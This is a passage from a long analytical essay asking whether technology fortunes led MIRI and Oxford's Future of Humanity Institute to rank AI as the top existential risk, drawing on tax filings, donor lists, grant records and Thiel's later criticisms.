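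Carey answered that computers already outperformed humans at chess and the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and that an AI better than people at hacking, trading or persuasion would have significant power. He admitted that it was harder to support the claim that people could do something useful about the risk. MIRI had made some interesting theoretical discoveries, and other groups had raised money and recruited experts, but none of this yet showed how to build a safe system.

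Bensinger's reply refutes the claim that MIRI relied on extremely small probabilities. It does not rule out the sociological explanation, because critics suspect that MIRI's donors or its members' training made the high probability seem reasonable.

### When nanotechnology came first

Defenders can argue from the earlier ranking that if a background in computing were enough to put AI first, it should have done so in 2001. The people around Bostrom already included many technologists then, yet he put nanotechnology first. He presented an early version of his paper that April in Palo Alto, at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, an organisation devoted mainly to nanotechnology. On 12 May he announced the paper on the Extropians' mailing list, a forum for transhumanists. His acknowledgements thank Brian Atkins of the Singularity Institute and Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company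 Sun Microsystems.

The evidence for this argument is thin, since one philosopher's rough ordering doesn't show what the community thought. Bostrom's audience may also have influenced his ranking. In a notice carried by the Foresight Institute, *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, he suggested that his paper might develop into a white paper for the institute. A writer surrounded by nanotechnology enthusiasts may give nanotechnology extra attention, and a writer surrounded by AI researchers may do the same for AI. On that reading, the ranking changed when the people around the writers changed, which supports the critics more than the defenders.

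Critics can also reply that the donors and the sums changed. In 2001 the Singularity Institute was less than a year old and FHI did not exist. By 2008 both institutes had private money. Musk and Open Philanthropy later gave much larger sums. According to Techdirt, in 2016 the careers organisation 80,000 Hours declared existential risk from AI the world's most pressing problem.

A background in computing that stays the same cannot explain a change by itself, but it could in combination with new money or new evidence. Programmers, for example, would probably notice progress in deep learning before biologists did. The argument from timing therefore rules out only the simplest version of the shared training claim, that a degree in computing is enough to make AI look like the greatest danger. It does not settle whether the money that arrived between 2002 and 2008 made the difference.

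### Asking the question and answering it

A middle view is that the members' background led them to ask about AI, but they ranked it first because of the arguments. People who wrote software, read science fiction and hoped that technology would transform human life were more likely than most to wonder what would happen if machines became cleverer than humans. They could have found good reasons not to worry, but on this view they looked for such reasons, found none, and so ranked AI first.

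Wiblin comes close to this position. He thought it natural that people in or near a field would notice its dangers first, and he guessed that the first warnings about nuclear weapons came from people close to the relevant physics. Nobody else could have known about the problem or judged the arguments. The physicists' training explains why they worried early, but it is no reason to think nuclear weapons were harmless.

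A commenter replied that researchers in every field tend to believe their own subject has great significance, and that they all sound much the same to outsiders. The comparison also overstates the evidence AI researchers had in 2002. By 1939 physicists had split uranium atoms in experiments. Nobody in 2002 had anything close to a superintelligence to experiment on, so those who worried about AI had to rely much more on reasoning.

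Matthews now holds a version of the middle view. He credits the people he met in 2015 with being open to an idea that he had dismissed because it sounded like futurism, a bias he thinks much of academia shares. He says the community's culture allowed its members to consider the idea, and that AI's later progress showed they were right to do so. He does not say that they ranked the risks correctly, and he points out that they disagreed with one another about AI's dangers. He adds that the same style of speculation went badly wrong for the Extropians. Matthews now works for Coefficient Giving, so he is a less independent witness than he was in 2015.

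The middle view explains the case of nanotechnology better than an explanation based on training alone. Transhumanist culture had put both AI and nanotechnology on the list of existential risks by 2001, and their very different progress later gave people a reason to separate them. That reason was much weaker before 2012, so for the years up to 2008, someone who holds the middle view has to say that the arguments improved, for instance through Yudkowsky's work, and persuaded people who had been free to reject them.

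The question and the answer may also not be fully separate, because a group that spends years on one question creates the same selection effect as a donor who pays for only one kind of research. The middle view therefore holds only if members seriously compared AI with the other risks and were willing to rank it lower, as Bostrom did in 2002.

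## Who paid for the Singularity Institute, and what they wanted

The Singularity Institute worked on AI from the day it opened, so any donor who chose that subject must have been involved from the start. The most likely candidates are Brian and Sabine Atkins, who founded the institute with Yudkowsky in July 2000. According to Timelines Wiki, it did not accept donations until April 2001, after it had become tax-exempt. The founders presumably paid its expenses until then. But Timelines Wiki gives neither the amount nor the source of the Atkinses' money, and MIRI's published donor lists omit them. These records therefore don't show whether a technology fortune started the institute.

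### A small budget and a few large gifts

The best evidence about the early finances is Form 990, the return US charities file each year with the tax authority. In *SIAI—An Examination* (2011), a LessWrong reader with no ties to the institute worked through the filings for 2002 to 2009 while deciding whether to donate. The filings show a very small organisation, with a balance of about $32,000 at the end of 2004.

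From 2002 to 2004 the institute paid Yudkowsky through research grants. *SIAI Fundraising* (2011), an earlier draft of the same analysis, reports that the grants were for work of special value to AI in general, to Friendly AI or to bringing about the singularity. Those terms would have covered building an AI system, theorising about it or warning against it. According to the filings, no "public funds" went into the grants, because Yudkowsky was an officer of the institute. If "public funds" meant donations from the public, people inside the institute were paying for his research, and the Atkinses are again the most likely source.

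Support from Peter Thiel, the PayPal co-founder, let the institute work on a larger scale. Between 20 December 2005 and 19 February 2006 he matched donations up to a total of $100,000. He joined the institute's board of advisers in February 2006 and helped start the Singularity Summit with the inventor and author Ray Kurzweil. Reason's *'Technology Is at the Center'* describes the party that launched the second summit in 2007, with perhaps 100 guests at Thiel's San Francisco home.

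Three people gave most of the money donated to the institute in 2007: Thiel ($125,000), Robert F. Zahra Jr ($123,000) and Brian Cartmell ($75,000). The LessWrong reader had expected many small donors but found "a heavy reliance on major donor support". According to the draft, Thiel's early support had made the institute's services possible, and the institute would have to cut them if it lost any of its major donors. But Thiel was not the sole patron, since he gave only 39% of the three donors' combined $323,000.

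The institute's finances remained fragile. In 2009 it discovered that a former contractor had stolen $118,803, and its assets at the end of that year would not have covered another year's spending. In February 2011 its staff told GiveWell (2011) that it spent about $500,000 a year. Yudkowsky earned about $80,000, president Michael Vassar $60,000 and researcher Anna Salamon $36,000. *SIAI—An Examination* estimated that Yudkowsky could have earned a fair amount more as a software developer. These salaries do not suggest that people invented the danger from AI to get rich, though they gave the staff a reason to want the institute to survive.

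### Where the larger sums came from

Funding grew quickly in the following years. According to tax data compiled by Civic Intelligence, MIRI's revenue in 2018 was $5,708,399, more than eleven times its annual spending at the start of the decade.

MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists donors who have given at least $5,000 and wish to be recognised. Twelve of them had given at least $500,000 by 30 April 2026. The table shows their totals, the dates in Timelines Wiki, and what MIRI and others report about their wealth.

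| Donor | Main source of money | Total given | First dated support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | Facebook | $15,925,143 | 2016 |
| Vitalik Buterin | Ethereum, a cryptocurrency platform | $5,411,216 | 2017 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Other donors | $3,372,000 | 2019 |
| Jaan Tallinn | Kazaa, Skype and later investments | $1,631,447 | 2010–11 |
| Thiel Foundation | PayPal and later investments | $1,627,000 | 2005–06 (Thiel himself) |
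| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | Other donors | $1,101,000 | No date given |
| EA Funds Long-Term Future Fund | Other donors | $788,994 | No date given |
| Jed McCaleb | Ripple and Stellar, two cryptocurrency systems | $773,137 | No date given |
| Loren Merritt | Software (video compression) | $750,000 | No date given |
| Edwin Evans | Co-founder of Linc Global | $639,196 | 2010–11 |
| Richard Schwall | Not stated | $573,730 | No date given |
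| Blake Borgeson | Not stated | $510,492 | No date given |

Together these donors gave $33.1 million. Of that, $26.1 million (79%) came from Open Philanthropy, Buterin, Tallinn, Thiel, McCaleb and Merritt, whose money appears to come from software, the internet or cryptocurrency. Another 16% came through three charities that pass on other people's donations, and some of that money probably came from technology too. The remaining three donors gave 5%, and MIRI does not explain how they made their money. Without the three charities, the technology donors' share rises to 94%. The critics are right that technology fortunes paid for most of MIRI's work.

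These figures are rough. They are running totals over more than twenty years, and some of the money arrived after 2020. They also include matching funds attracted by each gift, so a donor's total may be higher than what that person paid. The list leaves out donors who did not want to be listed. Zahra, for example, is missing, although he made one of the largest gifts of 2007.

The largest omissions are three anonymous investors in Ethereum. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists them among donors of at least $500,000: one gave in 2017, one in 2018 and 2021, and one in 2026. The page seems to rank donors by total given, since the named ones appear in descending order. If so, the investor at the top gave more than Open Philanthropy, and the three together gave at least $18.6 million. Counting them would raise the technology donors' share from 79% to at least 86%. This inference is tentative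 because the page omits a few donors who passed the $500,000 threshold, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

Most of this money came far too late to have put AI first, since AI reached joint first place in FHI's survey in 2008. Open Philanthropy and Buterin gave 64% of the $33.1 million. Open Philanthropy made grants of $500,000 in 2016, $3.75 million in 2017 and $7.7 million over two years in 2020. By July 2022 its grants had passed $14.7 million, according to the EA Forum. Buterin gave in 2017 and 2021, and Ethereum did not yet exist in 2008.

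The known large gifts from before that survey, Thiel's matching money and the three gifts of 2007, come to about $423,000, little more than 1% of the later total. There were other donations in those years, but a critic who believes that money produced the ranking has to explain how such small sums did it.

### From building AI to warning about it

The institute had so few sources of income in those years that a donor could have influenced it without giving much. We should next check whether Yudkowsky changed his mind about AI after a donor arrived.

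Yudkowsky dates his change of mind to late 2002. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, a 2008 essay, he recalls a "childhood technophilia" that made him treasure the future above his own life. He accepted that nanotechnology could wipe out humanity, but believed that if people survived long enough to create a superintelligence, it would be too clever to go wrong. He later added friendliness to his plans, but still did not feel that failure was possible. Then he re-examined the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 and concluded that, as far as they made sense at all, they would have been fatal. He decided that he should not start writing an AI until he knew how to make it safe.

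Yudkowsky's enthusiasm for computing had made AI look safer to him than nanotechnology, which counts against the simplest version of the shared training claim. But he wrote the essay six years after the event, when his salary depended on donors who took the danger of AI seriously, so it would be unwise to rely on his memory alone.

Some dated documents support him. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, which the institute published in June 2001, asked whether a machine mind would be benevolent or hostile and described how to design a benevolent one. So before his change of mind he already recognised the problem, but thought he was on the way to solving it. A month later the institute began work on Flare, a programming language intended to help build such a mind, but it cancelled the project in 2003. The timing fits his account, although the institute may have had other reasons for stopping.

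Yudkowsky still intended to build AI, though no longer soon. In April 2003 he told the institute's supporters that it needed bright programmers. From 2007 the institute's official purpose was to develop "safe, stable, and self-modifying" general AI, and a 2013 revision still allowed it to build a smarter-than-human system "as necessary". For more than a decade, the institute warned people about AI while planning, at least on paper, to build it. Yudkowsky's public campaign for a halt to advanced AI drew wide attention only in 2023.

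Money appears in Yudkowsky's reasoning at one point, as a constraint rather than a donor's instruction. A commenter under the 2008 essay quoted a message from 9 December 2002 in which Yudkowsky said he would like to see organisations work on enhancing human intelligence, and offered to share his ideas if somebody would provide at least $100 million a year. He wrote that nobody was paying enough attention to support such projects while computers kept getting faster, and hence the institute was "for Artificial Intelligence". He was choosing a route to the singularity, not ranking existential risks, but the message suggests that he worked on AI partly because it was the project that a few people with little money could attempt.

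This happened about three years before Thiel's matching challenge and eight years before Tallinn's, so neither man can have paid Yudkowsky to change his mind. The Atkinses could have, but they had helped to found an institute whose stated purpose was to create AI. If they were paying for a conclusion in 2002, it was more likely the optimistic view he was abandoning.

### What Thiel thought he was paying for

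Thiel now believes that the institute turned against the technology he had hoped it would advance. In a talk at the Oxford Union, transcribed in *Peter Thiel's second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023), he said that around 2003 people thought AI was somewhat dangerous but were still hopeful about it, though they would have to work hard to make it friendly. He remembered the institute as "accelerationist" and "utopian", wanting faster progress with a little care. When he renewed contact with its members around 2015, they no longer seemed to be pushing AI forward. He compared the group to an "escapist Burning Man camp" and said it had gone from transhumanist to "Luddite". He thought Yudkowsky confirmed this in April 2022 with a post saying that humanity would not solve the alignment problem and should try to die with more dignity.

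On this account, Thiel gave money to get AI built and got warnings about its dangers instead. The dates make that hard to accept completely. Yudkowsky says he had already stopped planning to write code when Thiel made his first known gift, and in 2005 the institute gave talks on AI and existential risk at Stanford University and elsewhere. Thiel could have learned of the danger by asking. He may well have known about it and assumed that the institute would solve it, since his own description includes the need to make AI friendly.

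The Singularity Summits, which the institute hosted while Thiel was one of its main donors, probably encouraged his optimism. They covered many emerging technologies and brought the institute's researchers, who worried about AI, together with people who looked forward to the singularity. The institute gave up the summits in 2012 and concentrated on research into AI safety. If Thiel's money influenced its message before then, it more likely made the institute sound hopeful than alarmed.

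His remarks have become harsher since the Oxford talk, but in August 2024 he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that although he disliked effective altruists and "luddites", he thought they were "winning the arguments" about AI (*Thiel on AI & Racing with China*, 2024). He added that he would probably want to become a Luddite too if the best story AI's supporters could tell ended with humans going to the glue factory like horses.

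By 2025 Thiel was describing the disagreement in religious terms. In a New York Times interview that June, quoted in The Nerd Reich's *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?*, he suggested that the Antichrist would take over the world by talking about "existential risk nonstop". In a private lecture in San Francisco on 15 September, according to Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is ‘Someone Like’ This AI Doomer*, he said the Antichrist of this century would be "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", someone like Yudkowsky or the climate activist Greta Thunberg.

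Thiel's position in 2026 was slightly more charitable towards Yudkowsky as a person. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, describes a theory that campaigners for AI safety mean no harm but, by asking for treaties and worldwide regulation, unknowingly build the institutions that a future tyrant would need. Lichtenberg finds it suspicious that Thiel's Antichrist looks so much like the people who want to regulate his companies.

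These attacks concern Yudkowsky and his allies rather than the institute's accounts, but they help test the charge. Thiel's financial and political interests now conflict with the conclusion he supposedly bought. MIRI classes his foundation as a past contributor, which means it has given less than $500 in the past five years. Losing his support did not bring the institute back to his view. By the time he complained in public, though, Open Philanthropy and the cryptocurrency donors had more than replaced his money, so MIRI could afford to disagree. A quarrel in 2007, when he gave a large part of its income, would have been a harder test, but there is no record of one.

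### Readers who became donors

Jaan Tallinn is usually said to have begun giving after he read Yudkowsky and found him persuasive. Kahn (2020), in *He’s worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, reports that Tallinn first became concerned about AI through his early investment in DeepMind. Both accounts may be partly true. DeepMind opened in 2010, and from 21 December of that year Tallinn and Edwin Evans were offering to match donations to the Singularity Institute up to $125,000.

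If Tallinn read Yudkowsky before he got involved with DeepMind, then Yudkowsky's argument persuaded him to give. If he got involved with DeepMind first, he may have started to worry because he had seen ambitious AI research up close, and his background in technology would be part of the reason he gave. Either way, he did not pay the institute to reach a conclusion, because it had already held its view for years. His shares in DeepMind, like Thiel's, gave him little reason to spread fear of AI.

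Tallinn also seems to have examined what he was paying for. In May and June 2011 he corresponded about the institute's work with GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky, who published a critique of the institute the following year. Kahn reports that Tallinn co-founded a centre at Cambridge University to study existential risk in general and gave money to FHI, so he did not fund only AI groups. He later gave the London company Faculty AI cryptocurrency worth about $750,000 for work on present-day problems such as bias and lack of transparency. He thought AI systems that people could understand would be more useful in medicine now and might be safer if they ever became cleverer than humans.

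There is better evidence that Yudkowsky's writing attracted some of the smaller donors. Timelines Wiki reports that at least four major donors in 2013 first discovered MIRI through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a fan fiction in which Yudkowsky taught his ideas about reasoning. The LessWrong reader who analysed the tax filings came to MIRI in a similar way, and after the analysis decided to give more than planned. MIRI's list of contributors also includes people who already supported its cause. Its former director Nate Soares gave $33,230, and Ryan Carey, who defended concern about AI against Matthews in 2015, gave $10,172.

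These people donated after they were persuaded. A critic can reply that a rationalist Harry Potter story will mostly attract readers who already enjoy science, puzzles and speculation, many of them programmers, so the people persuaded by the argument may not be representative of everyone who might have heard it.

Thiel and the other early donors also helped pay for persuasion, because their money helped keep the institute going while Yudkowsky wrote his series of essays on LessWrong. The institute's 2009 tax filing listed the completed series among the year's achievements and put the expense at $83,934. The essays brought in readers, some of whom became staff or donors. So a fairly small amount of money in the first decade could have had a large effect later, even though nobody told Yudkowsky what to write.

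### Bought, or kept alive

The record does not support the claim that donors bought the institute's conclusions. Yudkowsky chose AI before the institute existed, and he came to see it as a mortal danger before Thiel, Tallinn, Open Philanthropy or the cryptocurrency investors gave anything. The institute later moved away from what Thiel says he wanted. The Atkinses' motives remain unknown, and better records of the first five years could change this conclusion. But the Atkinses helped found the institute to build AI, so they are unlikely to have paid for it to warn against AI.

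The selective funding claim fits much better. For years the institute depended on a few large gifts from donors who thought the subject worth supporting when governments and ordinary foundations did not. Its move to California in February 2005 may have been decisive. A commenter on *SIAI Fundraising* doubted that Thiel would ever have supported an institute in Atlanta, and argued that donors like to meet the people they fund. Another thought proximity was overrated, since Thiel could afford to fly. Thiel's matching challenge came less than a year after the move, which suggests, but does not prove, that being nearby helped.

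The institute's accounts cannot establish that donors preferred AI to other existential risks. Every donor chose an organisation that already worked on AI, and people who declined may have objected to Yudkowsky, to the lack of results or to the whole idea of planning for the singularity. The institute's survival gave one side of the argument a full-time author and a growing audience. To show that this distorted the ranking of risks, a critic would still have to find a group that argued well for another risk, asked the same donors for money and got none.

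## Who paid for the Future of Humanity Institute, and what the money allowed

FHI is a better test than the Singularity Institute of whether donors led researchers to AI, because FHI turned to AI some years after it opened. If its donors caused that shift, we would expect them to have asked for work on AI beforehand, or to have given money that the staff could spend on little else.

### James Martin

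James Martin, whose money started FHI, was an IT entrepreneur who wrote more than 100 books, including a Pulitzer-nominated one on how computers would change the world. Ough (2025) describes in *The Anti-Catastrophe League* how Martin came to support Bostrom. The two had already come across each other when Julian Savulescu, another philosopher interested in human enhancement, told Bostrom that Martin planned to fund research at Oxford about the future. Bostrom made his case to the university's development office. According to institute legend, he then talked to Martin about existential risk and transhumanism at a donors' dinner and won him over, but Bostrom no longer remembers which dinner was which.

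In 2005 Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history, and a small part of it paid for FHI. Bostrom had published his ranking of extinction risks three years earlier. He brought his interests to Martin, and neither history of the institute suggests that Martin was looking for someone who would warn about AI.

Martin saw this century as a "make or break century" with many connected problems. The Oxford school he funded had several institutes working on specific topics, and FHI's job was to look for long-term issues that cut across them. Sandberg writes that Martin took a special interest in FHI's research and argued for it on his visits to Oxford, but mentions no request for work on AI. Martin died in 2013, the year before *Superintelligence* came out.

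FHI's brief did lean towards technology. On its first website, in October 2005, FHI promised to study how "anticipated technological developments" might change human beings and their condition. A researcher would more naturally respond to that by studying AI, nanotechnology or genetic engineering than nuclear war, since nuclear weapons were already sixty years old, but the brief gave no reason to prefer AI to nanotechnology.

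### The main sums

Sandberg's report gives these figures for FHI's larger sources of money:

| Funder | Sum | Period or year | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martin's Oxford school | £1.3 million | 2006–2012 | Starting and running the institute |
| Martin's Oxford school | £1.2 million | 2012–2014 | Long-range technological change and its social effects |
| Amlin, a reinsurance company | £0.9 million | 2013–2016 | Risks from the insurance industry's own models |
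| Private individuals | £760,000 | Before 2016 | Not stated |
| Future of Life Institute | $1.8 million | 2015 | Research on AI |
| European Research Council | €2 million | After *Superintelligence* | Decisions under deep uncertainty |
| Open Philanthropy | £1.6 million | 2017 | General support |
| Open Philanthropy | £13.3 million | 2018 | AI, biosecurity, long-term strategy and training |

For 2005 to 2016, Sandberg divides the funding into 60% from Martin's school, 20% from Amlin and 20% from private donors. The sums in the first four rows of the table come to £4.16 million and produce almost exactly those shares. His split therefore seems to leave out the EU's money for research on human enhancement, the Future of Life Institute's grants and the European Research Council's award. (He also mentions £225,000 from a private donor who supplemented the school's second grant. It is unclear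 whether the £760,000 includes this, but the shares barely change either way.)

The omissions make FHI look more dependent on Martin and on private donors than it was. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017) puts FHI's income at around £1 million a year and describes most of it as academic grants. At 2015 exchange rates, the grants from the Future of Life Institute and the European Research Council were worth roughly £1.2 million and £1.5 million. Adding them lowers the share from Martin's school from 60% to about 36%. This correction is rough because some of that money was for work after 2016, and Sandberg does not say how much the EU paid for the enhancement project.

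### Was Martin a technology funder?

By Sandberg's figures, technology money paid for most of FHI only if Martin counts as a technology funder. If he does, technology's share was at least 60% and could be as high as 80%, because Sandberg does not say how the private donors made their money. If he doesn't, the share was between zero and 20%.

The source of Martin's wealth clearly makes him a technology donor. A critic could add that a man who had spent decades writing about computers was probably more receptive to Bostrom over dinner than a property developer would have been. That is plausible, but a single donor isn't enough to test it.

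Martin's giving looks much less like the pattern the critics describe. The £2.5 million that FHI received from his school was less than 4% of his gift to Oxford, and the school worked on many of the century's problems. Even within FHI, his money paid for whatever the staff thought important. His giving is therefore evidence that a computing fortune helped to create the field, but it is also evidence against the donor choice claim.

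### From human enhancement to AI

The subject of FHI's EU-funded enhancement project suited transhumanists like Bostrom and Sandberg, and its Oxford researchers focused on ways to improve thinking and memory. Even so, Sandberg recalls that the staff tried to produce what the grant required while keeping some time for the questions that most interested them.

By 2010 FHI's enhancement work was coming to an end, even though the subject still had a large academic and public audience, which was a reason to continue. FHI's staff had decided that enhancement would probably have little effect in the coming years compared with AI and global catastrophic risks, and they thought the academic debate had settled into a few fixed positions.

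Bostrom began a book in 2009, and its AI chapter outgrew the rest because he found the problem of self-improving systems deeper and broader than he had expected. A study group at FHI discussed his drafts and wrote its own papers on points that came up. FHI circulated an early manuscript at its January 2011 AI conference, where Demis Hassabis spoke for the newly founded DeepMind.

The donors critics usually name were not yet funding FHI on a large scale. The known money came from Martin's school, academic grants and a few private gifts. The school's second grant, for work on future technologies, ran from 2012, after the conference. It was broad enough to support Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's well-known estimate that 47% of jobs might be at risk from automation, a subject that has little to do with extinction.

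Personal influence is a likelier explanation than money for FHI's focus on AI. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had belonged to the same transhumanist mailing list since the 1990s and often corresponded. Bostrom had also long been interested in AI. In a paper written in 1997, he predicted that computers would be powerful enough for human-level AI sometime between 2004 and 2024. According to Sandberg, FHI at first saw AI mostly as a way to greatly extend human abilities, and the risks became prominent soon afterwards.

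The AI chapter may have outgrown the others partly because the subject suited Bostrom. A philosopher can make progress on a superintelligence's possible goals with a whiteboard and a few colleagues, whereas work on engineered pathogens requires knowledge of virology. Bostrom had already said that he had nothing to add on nuclear war. The chapter's growth shows that he found a great deal to write about AI, but it doesn't show that AI was the greatest danger.

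Nanotechnology lost its place at FHI even though the institute had an expert on it. Eric Drexler, who founded the study of molecular nanotechnology, joined the staff in 2011, the year of the AI conference, and published a new book about the technology's potential in 2013. But his most influential work at FHI, *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), was about AI. It argued that people could get the benefits of superintelligence from many specialised services, without building a single agent that pursues its own goals. If FHI had dropped nanotechnology only because nobody was paid to argue for it, Drexler's arrival should have slowed the decline. However, one researcher may not be enough to revive a topic, and Drexler may have found more colleagues willing to discuss AI.

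At least one private donor seems to have given money specifically for AI before *Superintelligence* appeared. FHI hired the AI safety researcher Daniel Dewey in 2012, and a paper by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark gives his title as "Alexander Tamas Research Fellow on Machine Superintelligence and the Future of AI". Sandberg also mentions an Alexander Tamas Initiative on AI safety but gives no sum. Tamas may have been the unnamed donor of the £225,000. If he began giving around when FHI hired Dewey, his money arrived after FHI had turned to AI, and it helped make that interest permanent by paying somebody to work on it full time.

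### What FHI could not afford to study

The evidence so far favours the defenders, but the staff's complaints about money support the critics. In its first years FHI had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. Sandberg writes that they sometimes had to study less relevant subjects "just to pay the bills". They also felt strong pressure to write papers that ordinary academics would recognise. Academics from outside FHI sat on the panels that appointed new staff.

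Sandberg quotes a LessWrong comment that explains why FHI's research looked so scattered. Too few private philanthropists gave unrestricted money, so the staff had to "chase academic funding pots" and do work they considered less important. The commenter thought it would be unfortunate if donors then held that work against FHI.

In the same exchange, a reader objected that only Bostrom and Sandberg seemed to be researching the risks of AI. FHI replied that a high fraction of any unrestricted gift would lead to relevant research, and that its preferences at the time probably matched those of someone who shared the Singularity Institute's outlook. In other words, the staff expected more private money to lead to more work on AI and similar subjects.

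This was an appeal for donations, so its author had a motive to exaggerate what a gift would achieve. But Sandberg repeated the complaint in 2024, after FHI had closed and could no longer benefit from donations. He also advises founders of similar institutes that long-term money with few restrictions is worth more than a large sum. The complaint is credible, and it supports the selective funding claim, since FHI would have produced less research on AI with less private money.

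Academic funders have preferences too, however, so a critic cannot treat the research they would have supported as a neutral baseline. The EU's grant made human enhancement FHI's largest early project, but this does not show that enhancement was the most important subject in the world. Sandberg notes that public funders prefer topics with established prestige and an obvious home in one discipline. Existential risk had neither in 2005. If FHI had depended on such funders alone, it would probably have done less work on every existential risk, including pandemics and nanotechnology.

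The work for Amlin shows how far a funder with a specific question could influence FHI. Insurers rely on the same few models to estimate losses from hurricanes, earthquakes and other disasters. If a popular model contains a mistake, many companies make the same bad decision at once, which may endanger the whole industry. Amlin asked FHI to study this problem after the financial crisis of 2007–8. The researchers looked at errors in the models and biases in their users, and in 2015 they produced a system for scoring the risk.

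Amlin's £0.9 million paid for several years of research on Amlin's question, but insurance did not become a lasting interest at FHI. Sandberg considers the research useful but "not a natural fit", and FHI later handed it over to another Oxford group. FHI was interested in AI before it received large gifts for that work, and it remained interested under a series of different funders.

Unrestricted money also gave more power to Bostrom, who chose the staff. He hired people on contracts of two or three years, and Sandberg estimates that FHI offered an extension to only about 30% of them. Sandberg says the university made it almost impossible to dismiss anyone, so short contracts let FHI take chances on unusual candidates and keep those who suited it. This could also have filtered out people who thought AI was a distraction, even if nobody intended it to. Sandberg gives no sign that renewals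 depended on opinions about AI, and FHI kept Drexler, who criticised much of the field's thinking. Still, the case for a selection effect is stronger for FHI's hiring than for its early donors.

### The money that followed *Superintelligence*

FHI's income rose sharply after *Superintelligence* became a bestseller. Elon Musk praised the book in public, and Ough reports that he soon became a donor to FHI. In 2015, after Musk had committed $10 million to AI safety, the Future of Life Institute, which received most of its funds from him, held its first round of AI grants. FHI's researchers won $1.8 million. Musk's money very probably reached FHI through these grants, although Sandberg does not name him in connection with them and some of the $1.8 million may have come from other donors.

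In the same period, the European Research Council gave FHI €2 million for a project on how to make decisions when the precautionary principle is a poor guide and nobody can estimate the probabilities. So *Superintelligence* did not make FHI wholly dependent on money from people who feared AI, because a public funder was also paying for work on a question broader than AI.

Open Philanthropy then became FHI's most important funder, and Oxford credits *Superintelligence* with helping to persuade it. *AI*, an official Oxford statement of the research's impact, reports that Open Philanthropy's chief executive named the book among his reasons for taking the danger seriously. Universities write such statements to claim as much credit as they can, but Open Philanthropy's own explanation of its 2017 grant is consistent with Oxford's account. Open Philanthropy called the book FHI's most significant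 output and the best strategic analysis of AI risk to date.

Bostrom also influenced the funder directly. Nick Beckstead, who investigated the 2017 and 2018 grants for Open Philanthropy, had earlier written reports with FHI's researchers, including one for the Amlin project. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Nick Bostrom* (2015) records Beckstead asking Bostrom which research deserved support. Bostrom suggested that philanthropists focus on problems that would arise only with human-level or superintelligent AI, because somebody would pay for research with near-term uses anyway. He also recommended choosing capable people over promising projects.

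This is close to the reverse of the donor choice claim, since a researcher was telling a donor what to fund. But Open Philanthropy's confidence in FHI was not an independent check on FHI's ideas, because Beckstead had worked with the people he was assessing and had learned part of the subject from them.

In the same conversation Bostrom was still worried about nanotechnology, especially an arms race in new weapons and the deliberate release of machines that copy themselves. He thought faster progress in nanotechnology would probably increase existential risk. Within AI research, he thought faster progress would most clearly help in safety. A donor who accepted both judgements would find it much easier to fund work on AI than on nanotechnology, even without thinking AI more dangerous. The defenders can therefore explain the difference in funding without referring to donors' backgrounds, though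 their explanation relies on the judgement of someone whose institute stood to benefit.

About £1 million of the 2017 grant went into FHI's unrestricted reserves, which had stood at £327,000, and the rest was for junior staff. FHI explained in its announcement that it could now hire more flexibly because it would depend less on large academic grants, the problem the LessWrong comment had described years before. Beckstead had his own preferences, though, and was pleased that some recent recruits had backgrounds in machine learning. He thought FHI's expertise in that field and in biotechnology was still limited.

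The 2018 award was far larger, and according to Sandberg the donation behind it was the biggest Oxford's philosophy faculty had ever received. FHI grew to around 40 staff. Its Governance of AI programme, founded in 2017 to study how governments and companies should manage the technology, eventually became its largest team. If we treat the Future of Life Institute's grants as Musk's money, he and Open Philanthropy supplied about 74% of the total in the table. Counting Martin as a technology funder raises the share to about 85%. Whether we count him greatly affects the share for the years when FHI turned to AI, but it has little effect on the overall share because most of the money came later.

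Critics have good reason to say that technology fortunes made FHI large. But Bostrom had written the book before its richest admirers began to give, which suggests that the donors didn't choose FHI's subject. After 2014, the book attracted donors whose gifts paid for more AI researchers, and many more people at Oxford were working on AI in 2019 than in 2009.

### Paying for biosecurity too

The later donors paid for work on biosecurity as well as AI. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Biosecurity and Pandemic Preparedness* (2017) describes a grant of £88,922 to hire Piers Millett, who had worked for more than a decade on the treaty that bans biological weapons. In 2018 Open Philanthropy listed biosecurity, AI governance and a training programme for young researchers among the largest parts of its award. FHI's biosecurity team attended the treaty's meetings at the United Nations,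 studied how investigators might trace an engineered pathogen to the laboratory that made it, and asked when publishing biological research could help an attacker.

Open Philanthropy's grant labels also suggest that it was not trying to buy attention for AI alone. Five grants in its list come to about $16.9 million. It filed only the 2017 general support grant, about 12% of the total, under risks from advanced AI. It filed the largest grant, made in 2018, under global catastrophic risks as a whole. The labels are a poor guide to how FHI spent the money, since general support can pay for anything and the 2018 grant included AI governance.

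Ord wrote *The Precipice* at an institute that employed specialists in both AI and biosecurity, so a lack of colleagues who studied pathogens does not explain why he ranked AI first. But FHI started working on biosecurity late, as did the wider movement. By the time Millett arrived, FHI had already spent several years on AI, hired researchers for it and produced a bestseller on it.

Even with a rich donor, FHI could not always get biosecurity work done at Oxford. Much of the 2018 award remained unspent, which Sandberg blames on the faculty's limited capacity to hire and its later hiring freezes. Staff once counted 308 emails they had to read and write to get a small grant into FHI's account after the funder and the university had both approved it. According to Ough, a philanthropic funder offered during the first wave of COVID-19 to expand an FHI project that forecast the spread of the virus,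 but the university's rules made the money too difficult to accept, and the expansion never happened.

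## What other technology fortunes paid for, and how the largest came to AI

The records of MIRI and FHI can't show what people with technology fortunes usually fund, so a fairer comparison includes donors who made their money in technology but worried about other dangers.

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, is the best known. In *Munich Health Security Conference* (2017), a speech to security officials, Gates said that when he was young the world faced one existential threat, nuclear war. He said climate change had since become a second, and he added a deadly pandemic as a third "of equal importance", but he did not list AI. He cited models in which an airborne pathogen killed more than 30 million people in under a year, and he warned that a terrorist might design such a pathogen on a computer.

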